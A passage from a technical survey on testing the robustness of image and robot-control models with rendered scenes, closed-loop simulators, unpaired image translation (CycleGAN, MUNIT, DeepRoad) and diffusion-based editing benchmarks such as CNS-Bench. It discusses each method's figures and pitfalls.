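| PUG: ImageNet | Unreal Engine 5 | 88,328 | Singly: camera, pose, size, texture, light or background |
| Ruiz and colleagues | ThreeDWorld (Unity) | 272,000 | Singly: object rotation, camera circling, camera height, size or occlusion, each under 27 lightings |
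| Ibrahim and colleagues | Not named | About 7 million | Singly (1.1 million), in pairs (3.1 million) and all five together (2.7 million) |

Rendering every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. PUG: ImageNet has 122 images for each of its 724 3D models. Combining all its listed settings would take about 6.6 billion images, or more than three years on the 64 processors that rendered PUG: Animals in about an hour. Varying one factor at a time from a fixed default covers only about 12% of the possible pairs of settings. As a compromise, Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,000 random combinations per object from a grid of 146,410 for their five-factor images.

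The three studies also deal differently with the reality gap, the difference between rendered and real images. PUG reports plain accuracy. Swin, a transformer (a network that relates distant parts of an image directly), scored 83.6% on ImageNet photographs, 42.0% across PUG's backgrounds and 19.1% across its light intensities. Some of that drop may occur because the images are rendered. The ranking of models also changed, with a vision transformer slightly more accurate than Swin on photographs doing worse than Swin on every PUG factor.

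Ruiz and colleagues tried to remove the reality gap from the comparison. They kept only the objects that a model recognised in an easy reference view, then measured the share it still recognised after the pose, size or occlusion changed. If a model recognises 60 of 100 objects in the reference view and 45 of those 60 from above, it scores 75%. They compared Swin with ConvNext, a convolutional network of similar size and accuracy, which builds up an image from small local patterns. ConvNext was generally more robust to changes in pose and size, and Swin to heavy occlusion.

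This measure gives an unfair advantage to a model that recognises only easy objects in the reference view, because each model is scored on a different set of objects. ConvNext did better than Swin on the drawn images overall, so its lead in pose and size is probably not due to this advantage.

In the same study, moving the camera around an object changes the lighting as well as the viewpoint, because the main light may end up behind the camera or behind the object. When the researchers kept the camera still and turned the object instead, ConvNext's advantage shrank. They take this as a sign that ConvNext is also more robust to changes in lighting.

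Ibrahim and colleagues reduce the reality gap by training eleven models on the rendered objects before testing them. After fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, average accuracy on unseen objects in their standard setting was 82.7%. Varying one factor at a time lowered it by 50 percentage points for pose, 22 for background, 20 for size, 6 for position and 3 for the colour of the light. The study varied factors together mainly in training, where varying all of them improved robustness to pose the most.

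Compared with training only a final layer, fine-tuning increased the average loss from pose but reduced the loss from background. In a master's thesis that also uses rendered 3D images, Leinberger (2026) finds that fine-tuning often makes models rely more on background structures. The effect on background may therefore depend on the training images.

Lighting barely mattered in Ibrahim and colleagues' study but was the hardest factor in PUG. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the colour of a spotlight, which resembles the colour shifts that image models often see in training. PUG varied the light's intensity over seven levels, and the dimmest or brightest may hide the object from people too. A result for "lighting" therefore means little without knowing which property of the light was varied and over what range. PUG's low figures would be easier to interpret beside human accuracy on the same images.

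### Tests in which errors build up

All these sets consist of separate images, so a wrong answer to one has no effect on the next. A closed-loop test, where each answer affects the next image, needs an interactive simulator. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, lets testers control the weather, the map and the other road users.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second and its model steers one degree off the lane's direction. If that error stays constant, the car drifts sideways by 35 centimetres each second and crosses the lane marking after two or three seconds. But once the car is off-centre, the model may steer back, or the unfamiliar view may make the error larger. A tester using recorded images would see only a constant error of one degree, because the images contain only views from the path the original driver took.

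Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets simulated robots act for up to 220 steps, ten at a time, which makes up to 22 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, a robot would finish only 64% of full-length tasks. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a robot can often recover, so the relation between the error rate per decision and the task completion rate has to be measured.

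A closed loop also allows tests that leave the images unchanged. Chen and colleagues delayed some commands to the robot and dropped others. Averaged over seven models, success rates fell to 48% of their normal level with delayed commands and to 70% with dropped commands. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes a test in which camera images arrive late, so each one is correct but out of date.

However, once two models take different actions, they no longer receive the same images. A tester can then compare whether they finished the task, but not their answers frame by frame.

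### LIBERO-Plus and single changes

The most detailed closed-loop results here concern robot arms. LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks that runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator with much plainer graphics than Unreal's. *LIBERO-Plus* varies seven factors in 40 of these tasks to test models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives the average loss over ten models and the losses for two versions of one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, one with a fixed camera and a wrist camera and one with only the fixed camera.

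| Factor | Average loss, ten models | Loss with wrist camera | Loss without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 points | 37 | 79 |
| Robot's starting position | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Image noise, blur and fog | 40 | 20 | 44 |
| Object layout | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Light | 30 | 11 | 27 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 16 | 22 |
| Background textures | 23 | 5 | 3 |

The viewpoint changes affect only the fixed camera, so a robot with a wrist camera keeps one unaltered view. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera completely, models with a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of tasks. The paper's changes include moving the fixed camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubling its distance, though the researchers call them modest.

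Small losses don't necessarily mean that a model handles a factor well. Rewording the instruction lowered success only a little, but on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and robots often fetched the original object. Several models ignored added clutter but failed when the target object moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

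The published benchmark is harder than a random sample of such changes because its makers generated 14,000 cases, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and kept 10,030. Its scores are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen.

Two results suggest that viewpoint failures are easier to repair than they appear in the table. Training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised one OpenVLA-OFT version from 55.6% to 92.8% under new viewpoints, but the training viewpoints were only about five degrees from the test viewpoints. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, raised another model from 48.5% to 87.1% by adjusting about 4,000 parameters in its visual processing, using one demonstration per task. They conclude that the model could still control the arm but received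 distorted visual information. This second repair requires a demonstration from the new viewpoint, so it wouldn't help when somebody knocks the camera during a task.

### What happens when two factors change together

*LIBERO-Plus* also ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of six factors, leaving out wording. To test statistically whether two factors interact, the paper in effect predicts their joint effect by multiplying. If one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 50%, the two together should leave 40% unless they interact. The other obvious rule is to add the losses in percentage points. The predictions below start from the model's unchanged success rate of 97.1%.

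| Pair | Measured success | Prediction by multiplying | Prediction by adding losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and viewpoint | 37.7% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| Background and noise | 51.1% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| Light and layout | 57.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| Viewpoint and starting position | 19.1% | 23.1% | Below zero |

Success was below the prediction from multiplication for all 15 pairs, and significantly so, in the statistical sense, for 12. The researchers conclude that robustness to combinations can't be worked out from single factors. Only seven of the 15 pairs did worse than predicted by adding the losses, but adding is a poor rule for two very harmful changes because it can predict a negative success rate.

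Background with viewpoint and background with noise are the clearest interactions, because both are worse than predicted under both rules. A new background did little harm alone but much more when combined with a new viewpoint, so a tester who varied one factor at a time might have dropped it from the test. This agrees with the 3DB example of a single orange that failed, and it rests on far more data, though from one model in one simulator.

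### Successors in 2026

*LIBERO-Plus* is still in use. *CogACT2* (2026), for example, trains its robot model on the original LIBERO tasks and tests it on the LIBERO-Plus versions without further training. *APT* (2026) notes that none of the seven factors changes the task itself, so a high score doesn't show that a model can carry out new instructions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds disturbances that begin while the robot is working, because LIBERO-Plus makes its changes before the robot starts.

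Chen and colleagues' LIBERO-MOR is the broadest of the newer tests, with 22 kinds of change at three strengths and 13,200 runs per model. Seven models completed between 79% and 97% of the unchanged tasks, but only 40% to 63% of the changed ones. Covering part of the camera's view was the most harmful change, with models keeping an average of 33% of their normal success rate. With motion blur, they kept between 2% and 69%, so the average of 46% is a poor guide to most individual models. The benchmark applies one change at a time, which makes causes easier to identify but provides no more evidence about combinations than LIBERO-Plus did.

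### The limits of the asset library

An engine can use only the 3D models, textures and animations that somebody has built. This asset library limits Δ before the tester sets any range. Ruiz and colleagues found suitable models for only 18 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then dropped two classes, iPods and paintbrushes, because every network recognised them poorly, and seven individual models because of low quality or inconsistent size. PUG: ImageNet covers 151 classes with bought and freely available models. LIBERO-Plus draws its backgrounds from 950 textures and its clutter from 416 objects.

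A dataset can have many images but draw on a small library of 3D models. PUG: Animals has 215,040 images but only 70 animals, and its 3,072 images of one elephant provide no evidence about elephants of a different build. For a claim about animals in general, the sample size is closer to 70. Adding backgrounds and camera angles reduces the uncertainty about those 70 animals but doesn't make them more representative.

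Driving simulators also need a library of behaviour. A pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, or a car that reverses out of a junction, appears in a test only if somebody has written or recorded that movement. Missing weather effects are easier to overlook, because a slider labelled "rain" doesn't show which effects the simulator includes, and its maximum setting may only add more of the same drops.

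## Image-to-image translation learned from unpaired photographs

An image-to-image translator learns what snow looks like from photographs, so nobody has to model it. It needs one set of clear photographs and a separate set of snowy ones. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) used 1,273 summer and 854 winter photographs of Yosemite to translate summer scenes into winter ones and back. Their method, CycleGAN, is the starting point for most of what follows.

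### Learning snow from two piles of photographs

CycleGAN trains four networks together. G turns a clear photograph x into a snowy one, and F turns a snowy photograph y into a clear one. The other two are discriminators, one for each pile. The snow discriminator D gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is a real snowy photograph. The adversarial loss is:

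L_adv(G, D) = E_y[log D(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

E_y is the average over snowy photographs and E_x is the average over clear ones. D is trained to raise this value by giving real snowy photographs high scores and G's pictures low ones, while G is trained to lower it by producing pictures that D scores highly. If G becomes good enough, D can do no better than output 0.5 for every picture. A pair of networks trained against each other this way is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

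Nothing in this loss compares G(x) with x, so G could ignore the street in the photograph and return any convincing snowy picture. The cycle-consistency loss is meant to prevent that:

L_cyc(G, F) = E_x‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. If G makes a clear photograph snowy and F makes it clear again, the result should match the original, and the same should hold in the other direction. The full loss is the two adversarial losses plus ten times the cycle loss.

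CycleGAN is of limited use for robustness tests because its generator G has no parameter δ to vary. It returns one snowy picture for each clear one, so the reachable set contains only that picture and a test has nothing to search.

### The style code as a nuisance parameter

*Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MUNIT, a translator that supplies the missing δ. MUNIT splits each photograph into a content code, which holds the spatial structure, and a style code, which determines how that structure looks. To add snow, it keeps the clear photograph's content code and replaces the style code with a snowy one, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, which serves as δ. A decoder network then turns the two codes into an image.

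MUNIT keeps the adversarial loss and adds reconstruction losses. Encoding and decoding a photograph should return the same photograph, and encoding a translated picture should return the content and style codes used to make it. Without the loss on the style code, the decoder could ignore δ and always draw the same snow. Huang and colleagues prove that strict cycle consistency would leave only one output per photograph. MUNIT therefore uses a weaker requirement: translating a picture and then translating it back with its original style should recover the original.

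In the decoder, the style code sets a scale and a shift for each layer of features, which apply equally at every position in the image. The style code can change how the snow looks overall, but the content code determines where it lies, so a tester can't use δ to put snow on one pavement and leave the other bare.

Robey and colleagues, who used MUNIT for most of their learned generators, write the learning goal as:

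P_snowy = G # (P_clear × P_Δ)

The symbol # stands for a push-forward, the distribution that results from applying G to random inputs. If one draws a clear photograph and a δ at random and applies G, the outputs should have the same distribution as real snowy photographs. For example, if a fifth of the real snowy photographs show a blizzard, about a fifth of the generated ones should too. Training reduces a measure of distance between the two distributions.

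Robey and colleagues trained the translator on normally distributed δ, but then limited each of δ's eight numbers to the range from −1 to 1. All eight numbers of a standard normal draw fall in that range only about 5% of the time (0.68⁸), so the limit excludes most of the styles the translator learned. Even a translator that met the learning goal perfectly would not reproduce the real mix of snowfall within these limits.

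### Matching the piles does not match the pictures

The learning goal is to match whole distributions, so it doesn't determine which snowy picture each clear one should become. Suppose half the signs in each set of photographs are stop signs and half are yield signs. A translator that turns every clear stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and every clear yield sign into a snowy stop sign, can meet the goal exactly. The cycle loss doesn't rule this out if the reverse translator F swaps the signs back.

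Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved this in general. Let φ be any reversible rearrangement of the clear photographs that leaves their distribution unchanged, such as the swap of signs. If G and F have zero loss, then so do G∘φ, which rearranges before translating, and φ⁻¹∘F, which undoes the rearrangement afterwards. The discriminators see the same distributions as before, and the round trip still returns the original:

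φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x

According to *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026), such rearrangements exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. Newer architectures also have this problem. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) shows handwritten digits turning into different digits both in CycleGAN and in translators based on flow matching, which move images gradually from one distribution to the other.

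How often this happens depends partly on the network. Zhu and colleagues saw CycleGAN swap the labels for trees and buildings when it translated street photographs into label maps. But it barely changed dogs when it was supposed to turn them into cats, perhaps because its design suits changes of colour and texture better than changes of shape. That limitation is useful for adding snow, where objects should keep their shapes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

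One of several partial remedies is an identity loss, which penalises G for altering a photograph that is already snowy. Zhu and colleagues used it when translating Monet's paintings into photographs, because without it CycleGAN often turned daytime paintings into sunsets. Moriakov and colleagues show that it helps less when the two domains differ greatly, since the penalty then has to be weak and many wrong solutions still score nearly as well as the right one.

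A stronger remedy is to match the distributions class by class, for example clear stop signs with snowy stop signs. This makes the swap above impossible but requires labels on both the clear and the snowy photographs. Shrestha and colleagues need much less supervision. They prove that one correct pair of pictures is enough if each input feature affects only a few output features in a suitable pattern, and they find that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results on images of 128 by 128 pixels. However, they assume that each picture has exactly one counterpart and that the translation is reversible. Neither assumption holds for snow, because a clear street can look many different ways in snow and heavy snow hides what is under it.

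### Invented and hidden content

Content also changes when the two sets of images contain different things. Cohen, Luck and Honari demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) by translating brain scans from one type of MRI to another. Half of their source scans showed a tumour. They varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, trained a separate CycleGAN at each step, and used a classifier to detect tumours in the translated scans.

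The classifier found tumours in a larger share of the translated scans as the share of target scans with tumours rose. CycleGAN removed tumours from patients' scans when none of the target scans contained them, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of the target scans did. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but Cohen and colleagues used it throughout, so its errors are unlikely to explain the trend. The least affected network was trained on matched pairs to minimise a simple pixel difference, without a discriminator.

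Street photographs probably have the same problem. Snowy ones are likely to contain fewer cyclists, more headlights, barer trees and greyer skies than clear ones, and the discriminator can use any of these differences to recognise a fake. Training therefore pushes the translator to change them along with the snow. Erasing a cyclist makes the original label wrong, and adding headlights can cause a failure through glare rather than snow. MUNIT's theory explicitly assumes that both sets of photographs have the same distribution of content, so it doesn't cover this case.

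Translation can also fail on content missing from both sets of training photographs. When translating horses into zebras, CycleGAN failed on a photograph of a person riding a horse, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to training photographs that contained no riders. The best precaution is to collect both sets on the same roads, with the same camera and in similar traffic. A tester can also count the cyclists, cars and signs before and after translation.

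The cycle loss discourages G from removing content, since F can't restore what is gone, but G can satisfy the loss by hiding content in the translated image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, where they trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. In one case the round trip restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. G had stored the dots in a faint, fine-grained signal that people can't see. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

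A low cycle loss is therefore weak evidence that content is still visible. Adding snow can cause the same problem, because real snow covers lane markings that F then has to restore. G can either leave the markings visible, which makes the snow too thin, or encode them invisibly in the pixels. MUNIT is probably also susceptible, because it has to recover the content code from the translated picture, but Chu and colleagues studied only CycleGAN.

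The hidden signal could also affect the model under test. It resembles the small pixel changes that make adversarial examples, and a person checking the pictures won't notice it. To check for this effect, a tester can compress or slightly blur both the originals and the translated pictures. If the model then fails much less often on the translated pictures but is about as accurate on the originals as before, the snow probably wasn't causing the failures.

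### DeepRoad and steering in generated snow

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) was among the first to use a translator for testing. It used UNIT, a predecessor of MUNIT that maps corresponding pictures from the two domains to a single shared code, with no separate style. The clear photographs came from driving videos published by Udacity. The snow photographs were 1,000 frames from one 29-minute YouTube video, and the rain photographs were 1,000 frames from another of 69 minutes.

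They then gave the original and the translated frames to three neural networks that predict a steering angle. Since a road bends the same way in any weather, each network's two predictions should be close. This is a metamorphic test, which checks a relation between two outputs and so doesn't require the correct answer. The table gives the number of frames on which the predictions differed by more than 10 or 40 degrees.

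| Steering model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in Udacity's competition on ordinary footage, so the test revealed a difference that had not shown up there. It is less clear what the difference is. In rain, all 5,279 of Autumn's inconsistent predictions were off by more than 40 degrees, which looks more like a complete failure than difficulty detecting the road. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn performs poorly because it doesn't use earlier frames the way a recurrent network does.

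Autumn's failures could also be artefacts of the generator. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, but DeepRoad translates each frame separately. If the generated rain or snow changes between frames in ways that real weather does not, the flow will be wrong. Translating video from a parked car would show how much false motion the translator adds.

Using a single video per condition also makes it hard to separate the weather from everything else in that video. Zhang and colleagues count it as a sign of realism that one generated snow scene has a dark sky and light in front of the car, and that the rainy scenes are slightly blurred, as in the source videos. But the darkness may be specific to that drive, and the blur may come partly from video compression. The researchers also removed frames that showed windscreen wipers, so the generated rainy scenes lack wipers,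 which would often block part of the view of a camera behind the windscreen.

### Training on translated images

Robey and colleagues used translators mainly to train classifiers. In their experiments on CURE-TSR road signs, MUNIT learned each condition from unlabelled images at severity levels 0 and 2. The classifier then trained on labelled clear images and their translations. For each batch, the training procedure tried ten random draws of δ and kept the one with the highest loss.

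At level 5, the resulting classifier identified 70.7% of the signs in snow, about nine points more than the normally and adversarially trained classifiers described earlier. It scored 70.1% in haze and 74.8% in rain, compared with 47.5% and 66.9% for normal training. If anything, the comparison favours the other classifiers, because they had access to labelled images from level 2. So a translator that has seen only mild conditions can still help with severe ones.

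On ImageNet-C, the translator learned each condition from ten object classes, and the classifier was trained and tested on 50 others. The classifier trained on three random translations of each image, without a search for the worst one. Robey and colleagues compared this method with AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations.

| Condition | Normal training | AugMix | Translated images |
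|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

Guessing among 50 classes would score 2%, so the first three AugMix results are worse than chance. They suggest a fault in those runs more than a weakness in the method, and they shouldn't count as wins for the translator. In the other two comparisons, the translator does better than AugMix on frost but worse on fog, even though it had learned from foggy ImageNet-C images and AugMix uses general-purpose alterations that don't depend on the condition.

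All these experiments train classifiers for robustness, so they test the generator only indirectly. Training can tolerate a generator that sometimes erases a sign or draws the wrong kind of snow, because the good images outweigh the bad ones. But in a test, each bad image can cause a false failure. Higher accuracy after training shows that the translated images are useful for training, but not that each one is a fair test case.

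The conditions in CURE-TSR and ImageNet-C are also synthetic, so MUNIT was learning to reproduce computer-generated snow. Robey and colleagues used real variation only for brightness and contrast, by sorting photographs of house numbers and German road signs. For house numbers, training on dark photographs and their translations raised accuracy on bright ones from 30.5% to 70.9%, but brightness is much easier to translate than snow.

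One comparison gives some idea of how well learned snow carries over to other images. Without a translator, a classifier trained on clear CURE-TSR signs identified 52.0% of the snowy ones. A translator trained on CURE-TSR's own snow raised this to 74.5%, while one trained on ImageNet-C's snow raised it to 62.2%, less than half the gain. The two datasets' programs draw different snow, and the signs look different from ImageNet photographs. Either difference could explain the smaller gain.

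Robey and colleagues also measured how the generator's quality affects classifier accuracy. They saved a MUNIT translator for contrast in house-number images at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps and trained a classifier with each version. The 10-step version produced noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained without a translator. Accuracy increased as the translator improved. The experiment covered only one task and used training time as its measure of quality. Robey and colleagues point out that a learned generator is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

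### Mixing the codes of two faces

Gowal, Qin and colleagues, in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, do without the second pile. They use StyleGAN, a network that generates images from a series of codes. The coarse codes mostly control large features, such as the pose of a face, and the fine codes mostly control colours. To vary a face, they keep its coarse codes and replace its fine ones, for example with those of another face. Here δ is the set of fine codes, which they search by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Training on the worst variations they found reduced a smile detector's error rate by 21%.

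Gowal and colleagues are also more careful about Δ than Robey and colleagues were. Random codes with many components nearly all have about the same length, so StyleGAN was rarely trained on much shorter or longer ones. They therefore start their search from codes of the usual length.

To vary a real photograph, the method must first find codes that reproduce it, and the reconstruction is only approximate. Some of the difference between the photograph and its variation therefore comes from the reconstruction, so a tester should run the model on the unmixed reconstruction as well. The tester also cannot choose a particular condition, such as snow, because the available changes are limited to what the fine codes control.

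The method also assumes that the fine codes don't affect the correct answer. This is reasonable for detecting smiles, which don't depend on skin tone or make-up, but it would be wrong for detecting lipstick and risky for road signs, where colour is part of the meaning.

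## Editing photographs with diffusion models

MUNIT and similar translators learn a condition such as snow from photographs that somebody has to collect. Diffusion models train on huge collections of captioned pictures and already associate the word "snow" with snowy scenes, so a tester can ask for snow, fog or a sandstorm by name.

To train such a model, researchers mix each picture x with random noise ε:

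x_σ = (1 − σ)x + σε

At σ = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of σ and the caption, and learns to estimate the clean picture. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and lowers σ to 0 in about four to a hundred steps. At each step the network makes a new estimate and the software removes some of the noise. Early steps settle the layout and later ones add texture. This form of diffusion is called flow matching. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) count the move to it among the main changes in recent image generators in *Visual Generation in the New Era*. Older diffusion models weight the picture and the noise differently but work in much the same way.

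### Four ways to steer an edit

The simplest edit mixes the photograph with noise up to some level σ, then denoises it with a caption that mentions snow. That starting level is the nuisance parameter δ. Large shapes and areas of colour survive the noise, but small details such as the digits on a speed sign may vanish, and the network then generates replacements. Raising the starting level allows deeper snow but also increases the risk that the sign changes and its label becomes wrong. A variant called inversion replaces the random noise with noise calculated to reproduce the photograph. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the calculation assumes very small steps, so in practice the reproduction is approximate.

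Instruction editors change a picture to follow a sentence such as "make it snow". They learn from examples that pair a picture and an instruction with the edited result. From these examples they learn to usually leave the rest of the picture unchanged, but nothing in the method forces them to. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of precise edits, found that changing too much was pervasive among the 11 editors it tested, which included GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2.

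For these editors δ is the sentence, and its wording matters. *PICABench* (2025) scores edits on physical realism, and Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 58.3 to 68.0 when the instructions became more explicit. A sentence has no natural scale, but a tester can get a number by varying the guidance scale ω. The software computes the network's prediction v with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

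v = v_without + ω(v_with − v_without)

A larger ω usually strengthens the edit, though it can also oversaturate the colours.

Inpainting limits the edit to a mask M, which is 1 where the picture may change and 0 elsewhere. At every denoising step, the software overwrites the area outside the mask with the original photograph, noised to the same level. The caption and the mask's size and position together serve as δ. Anything inside the mask can change unintentionally, including an object's shape. Inpainting suits a new background or an added object better than weather, which affects the whole picture.

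Inpainting can leave faint changes across the whole picture, even outside the mask, according to *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026). In its experiment, 153 people recognised ordinary inpainted pictures as edited 63.8% of the time, but only 56.2% of the time when the changes were confined to the mask. A tester can paste the original pixels back outside the mask after the edit, but this may leave a visible seam.

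The last approach extracts a map of edges or depth from the photograph, and an extra network such as ControlNet steers the denoising to match it. The map preserves outlines or distances, while colours, materials and anything else it omits may change. The weight given to the map acts as δ, again together with the caption. The choice of map affects whether the label is preserved. A speed sign is flat, so its depth map contains no digits and the edit can change them. An edge map does contain the digits, but it makes fog harder to add, because real fog removes edges.

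### Tests written in words

LANCE (Prabhu et al., 2023) used an early diffusion editor to change test photographs in many ways. ImageNet-D (2024) used generated pictures of objects with varied backgrounds, textures and materials. Both tested recognition models, for which the correct answer is a single label.

Yin and colleagues extended the idea to segmentation, where an edit that moves an object's outline makes the label wrong. In their pipeline, a vision-language model describes the photograph and a language model changes one attribute of the description, such as the colour of a horse. The editor then applies the change, constrained by a mask, a ControlNet and features copied from the original picture. Without these constraints, changing an object's colour also altered details around it, which they call "edits leakage". To change an object's size or position, the pipeline rescales or moves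 it and inpaints the gap.

The test covered 13 segmentation models. Models that accept any class name as text and were trained on more data were no more robust to changes in size and position than models with a fixed list of classes. The pipeline uses another segmentation model to exclude badly edited regions from the score. This could hide real failures, because a region that is well edited but difficult may confuse that model too and so be excluded.

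Much of the work in 2026 deliberately changes the correct answer. *DreamRealm* (2026) starts from a wrong answer and edits the picture to make it correct. In one example, the question asks for the size of a red block and the correct answer is "small". GPT-Image-2 enlarges the block so that "large" becomes correct, and a separate model confirms this from the edited picture alone before people review it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses edits that contradict what models expect, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs or a traffic sign with the wrong shape. These edits often fail, and the paper interprets its acceptance rates as a sign of how hard it is to make such pictures unambiguous.

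As a useful control, the same paper also regenerates the ordinary pictures with an image model, so that both groups carry the same kind of artefacts. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) measures the effect of such artefacts directly. It took about 1,000 pairs of pictures and, in some of the pairs, used Nano Banana to reconstruct one picture without the edit. The models' scores on questions and captions barely changed. This is good evidence that the artefacts matter little for that editor and those tasks, but a classifier that relies more on fine texture could react differently, and the control takes little work to repeat.

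Edits can also be checked by where the picture changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits individual visual concepts with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. It automatically finds the relevant region and requires enough change inside it and little outside, allowing for small shifts of the whole picture. This check can't validate fog or snow, which change every region, but people can still judge the result. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), raters assessed realism and label preservation and found the paper's diffusion-made tests less ambiguous than those of an older GAN-based generator.

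Editors can also help test robots. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits a robot's camera images to change the lighting or background or add distracting objects. An anomaly detector then measures how unusual the edited images are to predict how much the robot's performance will drop. For driving scenes, *HorizonWeaver* (2026) offers five kinds of weather: sunny, cloudy, foggy, rainy and snowy. Using those five words as δ, a tester can find that a detector fails in fog, but not how thick the fog has to be.

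### CNS-Bench and its sliding scale

*CNS-Bench* was designed to replace the word with a number. It uses low-rank adapters, which are small sets of changes to a network's weights. Each change to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it takes far fewer numbers than the matrix itself. The software multiplies the adapter by a scale s before adding it to the original weights θ:

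θ* = θ + s · θ_adapter

Here s serves as δ. At s = 0 the model generates an ordinary fox, and as s rises the fox should gradually disappear into heavy snow. The researchers trained the adapter to move the model's noise prediction for "fox" towards its prediction for "fox in heavy snow". They trained a separate adapter for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, 1,400 in all, which took about 2,000 hours of GPU time. Six of the shifts are weather or airborne dirt, such as rain, smog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoon and graffiti.

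The starting pictures are generated too, so the benchmark doesn't edit photographs. Stable Diffusion 2.0 made them using word embeddings fitted to ImageNet. These embeddings raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the unshifted pictures from 68% to 74%. Every series keeps the same random seed while s rises from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout forms, so the fox should keep its place and pose.

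A strong adapter can also change a picture so much that it no longer shows its class. In a labelling study of snow and cartoon pictures, 2,740 of 2,966 pictures still clearly showed their class at scale 1.5, but only 2,110 did at 2.5. The researchers therefore built a filter from four measurements. Two compare the picture with text descriptions of its class, one with the shift and one without, and two compare it with the unshifted picture using features from the networks CLIP and DINOv2. The filter rejects a picture when at least two measurements fall below their limits. It caught 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones. A filter based on CLIP's text comparison alone caught 90% but wrongly rejected 36%. When people checked 300 pictures from the finished benchmark, they judged that three did not show their class.

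The evaluation uses a series only if the pictures at all six scales pass. That leaves 32,028 of the 70,000 series, or 46%. Series in which the snow buried the object are excluded, so the remaining ones are probably milder than a typical series at the same scale.

The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers. These are the average accuracies of five of them over all 14 shifts:

| Classifier | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
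|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 85% | 79% |
| DINOv2, large | 92% | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP, large | 87% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet only | 87% | 86% | 77% | 69% |

ConvNeXt-B is six points ahead of CLIP on the unshifted pictures, level with it at scale 2 and three points behind at 2.5. A benchmark with a single severity would have shown only one of these results. Rankings can also change with severity within a single shift. Among the architectures compared, the basic vision transformer lost the least accuracy at a mild painting style and the most at a strong one, while the order for some other shifts hardly changed.

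The filter may favour the CLIP and DINOv2 classifiers, which lose the least accuracy in the table, because it keeps pictures that CLIP and DINOv2 still associate with the class. Their larger training sets could also explain their smaller losses. The researchers kept networks trained on ImageNet out of the filter to reduce bias, but this doesn't help when the models under test are related to those in the filter. Repeating the comparison on the human-labelled pictures would show how much the filter matters.

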